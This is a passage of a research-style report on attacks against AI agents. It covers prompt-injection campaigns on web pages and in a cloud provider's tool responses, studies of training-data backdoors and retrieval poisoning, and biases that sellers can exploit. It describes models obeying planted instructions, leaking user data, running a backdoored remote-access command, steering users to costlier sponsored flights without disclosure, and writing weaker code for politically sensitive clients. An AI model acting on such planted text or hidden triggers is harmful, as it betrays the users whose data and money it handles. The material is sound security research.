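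Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the $3 price might be deliberately low, since it could avoid both fraud alerts and the spending limits that people set for their agents. Small fake invoices get past accounts departments for a similar reason. The site also showed the same payment options to human developers, and a tired programmer might well have paid too.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and recommend it first. This resembles planting a false entry in a trade directory more than sending a false invoice, because the victim would be a person who trusted the recommendation. In Zscaler's tests, no model accepted the fake site when it could compare the two sites. When the real site was missing, one model accepted the fake site when it appeared alongside other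 web sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone. Zscaler reported no victims.

Neither campaign exploited a flaw specific to one product, so no single vendor could issue a patch. Zscaler configured its own products to detect the pages.

### Companies that instruct other people's agents

Legitimate businesses also write instructions for other people's agents. In early December 2026, a developer on the Chinese forum V2EX reported strange replies from Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud computing provider. He had been using an AI agent to make routine queries about his account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return a block of English text with a request for the agent to provide information.

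According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text requested the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The developer said his queries required none of this. An agent running on a developer's own computer could have found most of it easily.

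On 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. The company described the text as a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an unusually high rate of requests. It said it would use any collected details only for security and would stop returning such measures as prompts.

The developer did not supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any such information. Its explanation also does not explain why the developer could get the same text with a single request, but only if the request carried the official tool's identifier. His checks pointed to Alibaba's own service as the origin, though another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

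A similar experience for a person would be ringing the bank about a bill and having to answer a long "security questionnaire" about their employer and their computer. The caller has dialled the right number and the operator works for the bank, so there is no impostor to detect. The developer likewise confirmed that his connection to Alibaba Cloud was genuine, so he knew who was asking but not whether his agent should answer. The questioning seems closer to a dark pattern than to fraud, but it still counts as prompt injection because the user had not asked for it.

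Some companies have used prompt injection to get better recommendations from AI, not to break into anything. Check Point Research cites a Microsoft finding of 50 cases, from 31 companies, in which a "Summarize with AI" link carried hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. This could be compared to a supplier slipping a flattering note about itself into a buyer's files.

### How often people try it

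Published counts of prompt injection mostly measure attempts. A detection means that a researcher or a filter found text that appeared to instruct an AI system, not that an agent read or obeyed the text or that anyone lost money.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Check Point Research instead measured the prompts that its own security products observe.

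| Who counted | Where they looked | What counted as a detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses archived in October 2025 | Text that matched a list of known phrases and that reviewers judged to be an instruction to an AI system | 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages |
| Google | Several versions of an archive that holds 2–3 billion pages a month | Text that matched common patterns, which Google then sorted with its Gemini model and checked by hand | A 32% rise in the malicious category from November 2025 to February 2026 |
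| Check Point Research | Prompts that its products observed | A long prompt that the products identified as malicious | A roughly fivefold rise from March to May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts |

The count by Khodayari and colleagues works out at about eight pages per million. They found more examples using two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of these cases.

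Khodayari and colleagues sorted the texts by apparent purpose, allowing a text to have more than one. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The largest group, at 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. There were 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material, 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, and 1,521 that promoted a product, a source or a person. The promotional texts included 48 that recommended a job applicant to automated screening software.

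In the Common Crawl part of the sample, the website's own operator wrote about four in five of the texts. Much of the prompt injection on the open web therefore seems to come from site owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages. These owners are more like householders turning away door-to-door salesmen than like swindlers.

Google similarly found many pranks, some attempts to win better treatment in AI summaries, and one site that tried to send visiting agents to a page that never finishes loading. It also found some instructions to delete a user's files, which it thought unlikely to work, and a few attempts to steal data. It did not see significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. More worryingly, Check Point Research cites another study that verified ten cases on live websites, aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys.

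Both searches looked for familiar wording, so they could easily have missed a text that read like a routine business request. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and email inboxes, where both EchoLeak and the restructuring email would have arrived. The low count on public pages is therefore weak evidence of how often criminals send such emails.

False alarms are also common. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of the 31,206 passages that matched the phrase list or came from the two other search services, because they were harmless uses such as tutorials and news articles. Google had the same problem in its early experiments, where most matches came from people writing about prompt injection. A security product that flags prompts automatically may raise some of the same false alarms.

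Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such texts work by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The models mostly ignored the planted instructions, and even the small models obeyed at most 8% of the time. The test covered only summarising, and the models had no tools to misuse.

The number of successful attacks therefore remains unknown in all three sources, but Google and Check Point Research both found that attempts were increasing. Google's 32% rise is hard to interpret because it did not publish the initial number of malicious pages. Google does give a reason to expect more attempts. Attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and until recently agents often could not carry out the harmful action reliably even after an injection had worked. As agents become more capable, attacking them becomes more worthwhile.

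Check Point's detections of long malicious prompts rose, while its detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point Research reasons that long prompts are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages, so the rise is "consistent with" more indirect injection. The inference is reasonable, but the company did not count indirect injections themselves. SmarterArticles nevertheless reported the increase as a fivefold rise in "indirect prompt injection detections".

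The growing use of agents could also explain some of the change. Check Point Research observes that, as agents have spread, prompts now include large blocks of outside text, which gives attackers more places to hide instructions. More outside text would also give a filter more harmless material to flag by mistake. The rise covers only three months, and the company reporting it has a commercial interest in the problem. Check Point (2026) promotes its own defences against prompt injection in the article that announces the figure.

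## How does poisoned data make an agent do harm?

Data poisoning changes the model itself. The planted text may be gone from the web by the time the agent starts work, but the model still has the behaviour it learned from that text. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker's text has to be in the agent's context when the agent misbehaves.

### How a model learns a backdoor

During training, a program shows the model text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Thousands of different continuations can follow most words, so the model needs a lot of text to learn what usually follows them. If a rare string of characters always precedes the same kind of text, that pairing is much easier to learn. A small number of examples can be enough because nothing else in the data contradicts it.

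To create a backdoor, an attacker plants documents that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. The rest of the data teaches the model to behave normally. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the result as a rule with two branches. Let o be everything the agent observes, t the trigger, and π the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing an action:

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π(o) = π*(o) if it does not.

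Poisoned data can plant a backdoor in an agent, so that it follows its normal policy until a trigger appears in its input and then switches to a harmful one. Ordinary tests measure only the normal policy because they don't contain the trigger. To find the backdoor by testing, a firm would have to guess the trigger, and the attacker could have chosen almost anything.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the backdoors it studied, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however much data the model is trained on. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text.

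Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight setups, they trained three models with 100 planted documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

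The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The planted documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model learned from 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

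420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For someone who had read a million pages, this would be fewer than two pages. In the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of data, a share more than 20 times as large, and the backdoor worked about equally well. If an attack did require 0.1% of the largest model's data, the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

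Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. They found the same pattern with two other backdoors, one that made an existing model switch from English to German and one that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the chatbot experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

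The main experiment by Souly and colleagues produced only gibberish, which is disruptive but does not steal data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rightly cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex method of stealing data.

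### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested some of what Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that would give an outsider control of the user's machine.

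Hu and colleagues compared trigger text that could turn up in the user's ordinary work with trigger text that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once.

| Model size | Trigger from ordinary work | Trigger placed by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
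| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so the poisoning did not show up in the scores.

These results show that a backdoor from the earliest stage of training can survive clean later training and lead to an action, but not that 250 documents are enough to achieve this. The 0.1% share came to roughly half a million short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest agent produced the command for only 1.4% of test requests, though this was a single run using the weaker kind of trigger, which the attacker has to place. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount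 that reliably produced gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues. A backdoor that has to survive later training and cause a harmful action therefore seems to need far more poison than one that produces gibberish, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much more.

The evidence on whether later training removes backdoors is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time, but clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that harmless reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could strengthen a backdoor that had been almost inactive. A developer who finds no sign of a backdoor at one stage therefore can't assume that the next stage is safe.

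The constant-number finding is also specific to backdoors and doesn't extend to every kind of damage from bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much corrupted text worsened a model's predictions of clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share of the data and C and a depend on the model and its training. General quality thus depended on the proportion of corrupted data. This makes sense if corrupted text competes with clean text on the same subjects, whereas a rare trigger has no clean text to compete with.

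### Can an outsider reach the training data?

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish them and hope that a developer collected them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that a developer would collect comments left on other people's web pages. They simulated the process on archived pages to avoid posting on live sites.

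They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. When they inserted text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated commenting could cover that many, but they found that text in automated advertisements would not reach the training data.

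Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over its competitor. The models learned the preference, but later clean training removed more of it from the larger ones. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor. This may be because ordinary training data contains a lot about well-known companies and nothing about a secret trigger, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

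### When an agent learns from a compromised example

Besides training on text from the web, agents need training in how to use tools. Boisvert and colleagues studied three ways an attacker can interfere with this training. The attacker can supply poisoned examples, offer a ready-made model that contains a backdoor, or manipulate the websites and tools where a developer collects examples.

The three routes were tested on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses a company's tools to deal with simulated customers, and in WebArena it operates working copies of websites. The harmful action was to send a user's confidential information to an outside server. Each route succeeded more than 80% of the time.

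For the first route, the researchers mixed poisoned examples into about 4,000 customer service examples. The agent never leaked data with 40 poisoned examples, leaked it in about 1% of tasks with 80, and leaked it in 97% with 100. A developer who tested only up to 80 would have concluded that the danger was negligible.

To test the case of a ready-made model, Boisvert and colleagues further trained backdoored models on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. These models had been heavily poisoned, with 50% and 25% bad examples, so a backdoor made with less poisoned data might not last as well.

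The harm from a prompt injection ordinarily ends with the session, but a manipulated environment can make it last by corrupting training data. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent working by itself and train a cheaper "student" to imitate the recordings. If the teacher visits a web page with planted instructions to leak data and obeys them, the recording goes into the training data, and the student can learn to treat the leak as a normal part of doing the job well. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the training data, only control of something the teacher reads.

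To check that this was more than ordinary prompt injection, the researchers tried the same planted text on the student before and after training. The text worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before training, and in 100% and 92% after. Because the researchers trained and tested with the same text, the results show that the student learned to follow that text, but not that it became more susceptible to prompt injection in general.

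The student completed 44% of τ-Bench tasks after the poisoned training, up from 23%, so the developer would probably have been pleased with it. In a separate test, clean reinforcement learning raised another backdoored agent's completion rate from 35% to 45% but left its leak rate at nearly 100%. The training rewarded only finishing the task, and the agent could still do that while leaking the data. The safeguards that Boisvert and colleagues tried mostly missed the attacks or raised too many false alarms to be useful.

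### Poisoned documents and memories

An agent whose model has not been poisoned can still do harm if it consults false material. Many agents search the web or a company's files, and some save notes in a "memory" for later sessions. Security researchers call tampering with these sources retrieval poisoning or memory poisoning, and news reports often confuse it with the poisoning of training data.

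*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and puts memory and retrieval poisoning in a different class from backdoors. Both can cause harm long after they are planted. They differ in where the planted material stays until then, which determines what the victim must do to remove it.

| What the attacker alters | How it affects the agent | What removes it |
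|---|---|---|
| Training data | It changes the model's parameters | Further training in some cases, otherwise a new model |
| The agent's saved memory | It enters the context when the agent recalls it | Deleting the entry |
| A document or web page | It enters the context when a search finds it | Correcting, removing or blocking the page |

The closest human equivalents are a bad education, a forged entry in one's own notebook and a false page in a reference book.

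Poisoned documents may contain instructions, which makes them a form of prompt injection too, or they may contain only lies. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation in China made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews and rankings of it online. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

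Bi and colleagues ran a controlled version of this with ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They mixed 770 pages promoting invented brands into a collection of about 72,000 real pages and asked the agents for shopping advice. The fake pages contained no instructions to the agent. Agents with standard instructions endorsed the fake brands they came across in 27% to 69% of cases, depending on the model and how elaborate the fake pages were. These figures include weak endorsements, such as calling a product worth considering.

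One version of the fake pages only asserted the claim, another worked it into a natural-looking guide or review, and a third supported it with invented ratings, certificates and customer feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the brand 30% of the time after reading the bare assertions and 52% after reading the invented evidence. Several other models showed no steady rise, but on average the agents became worse at recognising the evidence as unreliable.

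With standard instructions, agents that had seen a fake brand obtained independent evidence about it in only about 2% of cases. A warning about manipulated pages raised this to 17%, and overall endorsements fell. But even with the warning, endorsements rose from 29% for pages with bare assertions to 39% for the most elaborate pages, while agents checked both at the same rate. The Arup employee made a similar mistake when he took a video call as confirmation of an email from the same fraudsters.

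*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a single planted page often has little effect on modern search agents, because they follow up and compare sources. The attack becomes much more effective when the attacker can place consistent evidence throughout the agent's search. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that many different questions lead agents to the same popular discussion pages. When the researchers poisoned a whole discussion forum, agents cited the planted text in 30–53% of cases, although it made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. Ignoring discussion pages altogether blocked the attack but made the agents' reports worse.

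### The Pravda network

Researchers and journalists staged all of these attacks. The most disputed real campaign involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network from their training data, and it puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites attract few human readers, and some researchers think they are really aimed at AI, a tactic these researchers call "LLM grooming".

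In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and found that 33% of the answers repeated them, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) connects this finding with an earlier warning from the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, that the network seemed to target chatbots.

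Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot that repeats a false story may have learned it in training or found it through a web search while answering, and counting bad answers doesn't show which.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the grooming explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They argued that chatbots cite the network mainly because of data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Someone who asks about an obscure claim may get a propaganda site because nobody else has written about it. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers even though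 they had flagged the claims as disinformation.

In their own test, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, usually while casting doubt on it. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. If the network had thoroughly corrupted the models, broader questions should have produced citations too.

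This is good evidence against the most alarming version of the claim, but the test was small. Alyukov and colleagues say they could not rule out invented answers or a campaign deliberately targeting data voids. They doubt there was such a campaign because the network copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the subject.

Later results depend heavily on the questions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested models only on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, and Claude did so in 28%. These figures describe the worst case rather than what users generally see, so they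 don't contradict the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

The think tank Demos studied a different source, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the organisation's claims and 52% directly rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Demos attributes the problem to false material on websites that look trustworthy to a chatbot searching the web, which is retrieval poisoning.

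There is also evidence of intent from another operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents set out plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. One proposal for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages. At least three encyclopedia sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents do not show whether the plans changed any chatbot's answers.

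"Grooming" and "data voids" are therefore compatible explanations, since grooming is what a propagandist is trying to do and data voids are the conditions in which it works. Lawfare takes this middle position, attributing some chatbot errors to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems and others to disinformation that propagandists spread so widely that it reached search results, without intending to affect AI. The evidence for an effect through web search is fairly strong, at least on obscure subjects. The effect through training remains unproven, although it is more plausible in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media from various governments made up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur. Such material could slant a model even if nobody published it with AI in mind.

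### A false manual, indoctrination or a sleeper?

A model can pick up a backdoor from poisoned data much as a clerk can learn a false procedure from a falsified training manual. Suppose someone slips a page into the accounts department's manual that tells clerks to pay invoices with a certain reference code into a different account. A new clerk would follow the page in good faith. The student agent in *Malice in Agentland* is more like an apprentice who watches an experienced colleague obey a forged notice and concludes that this is how the job works.

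The clerk would be much easier to correct than the backdoored agents. The clerk could show an auditor the page, and would probably stop once a manager explained that it was false. The agents kept leaking data after training on thousands of clean examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because those examples did not contain the trigger, which is like giving the clerk more lessons on other parts of the job without mentioning the false page.

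Indoctrination is a poor parallel for backdoors. It usually takes long repetition, so two pages in a million would not be enough, and it changes how a person thinks about a whole subject, which other people tend to notice. It is a better parallel for attempts to shift a model's general opinions, as when Graf and colleagues planted company preferences, and for what critics believe the Pravda network is trying to do.

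A backdoored agent behaves much like a recruited insider who waits for a signal. Both do good work, pass the usual checks and cause harm only on a particular occasion. But the insider knows about the arrangement and has to hide it. They may have unexplained money or suspicious contacts, and they may lose their nerve or confess. These experiments give no evidence that a backdoored model is knowingly hiding anything, so questioning it about its loyalties would probably reveal little.

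A backdoor responds to its trigger whoever supplies it, whereas a human insider can ask whether a signal really came from their handler, and can wait if the moment seems wrong. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger was text from the user's own work, so nobody had to send a signal. The agents could only reproduce one fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, as a competent spy would.

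A backdoored accounts agent would act like a sleeper spy, but it would have learned the behaviour from bad information, more like a misinformed clerk. It could also do more widespread damage than either, because every firm that installed the same poisoned model would get the same backdoor, whereas a spy agency has to recruit its insiders one at a time.

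## When does a bias built into a model become a security weakness?

A model acquires most of its biases without anyone planning them, whereas someone has to plant a backdoor. Patterns in the model's training text may lead it to prefer the first item in a list, or a famous brand. Such bias makes the model unfair or unreliable, but most of it is not an attack, and usually no outsider gains from it.

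A bias becomes a security weakness when someone other than the user can predict it and use it against the user. Some biases are much easier to exploit than others. If the accounts agent trusts tidy invoices, a fraudster can produce one in minutes. Exploiting a trust in suppliers with a ten-year payment record would take much more work.

A model's bias may be an accident of training, or it may follow from a policy, such as the developer's own rules or a law the developer must obey. Somebody may also have planted it for their own benefit. These causes can produce the same behaviour, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the training data, internal documents or the people involved.

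### What agents buy when the user leaves the choice open

Shopping is a good place to look for accidental biases, because users rarely specify everything they want and the agent must decide the rest. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models 3,600 choices between two or three real New York hotels, and repeated each choice with the options in a different order. Five small models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, picked the earlier-listed hotel between 88% and 100% of the time. A booking site that controlled the order of its listings could decide almost everything that agents built on these models booked.

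The other 23 models did compare the options, but their choices differed widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Eleven of the 23 preferred all five big hotel chains in the test to a comparable independent hotel, but only seven did once Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different developers, which gives no sign that any developer set out to favour particular chains.

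Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured what a seller or a platform could do with such preferences. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices and ratings a little, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, so the labels carried no information about quality. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product j has a utility Uⱼ and the agent picks it with probability

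P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label added 1.060 to a product's utility, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.060, or about 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. The label improves them to 2.89 to 9, which is a 24.3% chance. The same product would rise to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label had the opposite effect and lowered the chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

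All three models also favoured products in the top row, though they preferred different columns. If Claude Sonnet 4 had a 4.5% chance of buying a product in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to buy the same product in the middle of the top row. For that model and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row roughly offset a doubling of the price. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference.

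Sellers could also gain by rewriting their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model revise one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the revisions had no significant effect, but one raised the share by 23.6 points.

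The order in which offers arrive may matter even more than their order on the page. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and contractors. Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. The paper puts the advantage over later offers at 10- to 30-fold, though in the mildest case it reports, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the first offer was only 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. This bias harms the user only when a later offer is better, because a seller with a worse deal can then win by replying faster.

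These biases depend on the setting. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row in the mock shop, but in the simulated market they showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of a search list. A firm that tested its agent on one website could easily miss a bias that appears on another.

None of this involved fraud. A seller who improves a description is doing ordinary marketing, and shops have always charged more for the best shelf space. Trusting a platform's endorsement is also reasonable as long as the platform controls who gets one. But a dishonest seller can influence an agent in the same ways, and an agent with a payment tool may complete the purchase before its user has seen the alternatives.

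### Slants that follow from a policy or a law

A company that runs a shopping assistant may want it to favour the company's sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far models would go along with this. The instructions for their flight-booking assistant suggested but did not require that it favour certain airlines when recommending flights. The assistant then had to choose between a sponsored flight and a non-sponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

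Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%). In a related test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. The instruction came from the company running the assistant, but all the models received the same one, so the differences between them must come largely from training.

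A human travel agent on commission has the same conflict of interest, and a customer can often avoid its effects by asking the right question. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the sponsored product would harm the user. The conflict may also do less damage than one would expect from the percentages. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive assistant greatly increased the choice of sponsored e-books compared with ordinary search placement. When participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, the persuaded group did not value its books significantly less.

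Sometimes a government sets the policy. Article 4 of China's rules for generative AI, translated in ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The rules cover only organisations that offer such services to the public in mainland China. But if a developer trains one model for every market, users abroad get the same slant. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the censorship in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, persists across languages and passes to distilled models, which are trained on R1's answers.

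Outright refusals are only part of this slant. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, such as a referral to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these deflections. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found material in DeepSeek's written reasoning that was missing from its final answers. Most of it concerned criticism of the Chinese government or calls for collective action.

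American developers' policies also affect what their models refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on Wikipedia articles, which contain little that breaks any rules. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, more often than DeepSeek's model in English (2.5%) or Chinese (2.7%). The refused subjects differed, with GPT-5's including political discourse and DeepSeek's including freedom of speech in China.

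Reports on Chinese models often discuss political slant and weak security together, which makes them easy to confuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which came from a US government centre with an interest in the success of American AI, names both as possible risks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports two of the evaluation's results. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as US models did. DeepSeek's most secure model was also 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. The second result concerns vulnerability to prompt injection, which a model could have without any political slant.

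An agent that refuses or evades political questions is mostly a nuisance to a firm that uses it for other work. Its political bias would be a security weakness if it also damaged that other work without anyone noticing.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure software when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers ran the openly available model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the effect.

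They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 variants of the context, such as who the software was for and where that organisation was based. None of these details had any bearing on the task. They sent every combination to the model five times:

50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

Another language model judged the security of each answer from 1 to 5. To check the judge, a person scored 85 of the answers by the same method, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

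Without any added context, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. In the most quoted variant, which described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. The increase is

27.2 − 19 = 8.2 percentage points, and 8.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 43%.

CrowdStrike describes this as "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, as "up to 50%". Each variant produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 flawed programs.

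In the study, when the researchers asked R1 to write payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote secret values into the code and said the code followed PayPal's best practices. It also built a working website for a Uyghur community group, but anyone could open the administrator's page. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much less serious.

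R1 refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be part of the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area worsens its behaviour in unrelated ones. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the party line, the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, and this may have affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike presents this as a guess and says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

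Others were less careful about intent. The Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Politico the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine US security. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2025) replies that the technical findings do not entirely justify such comments.

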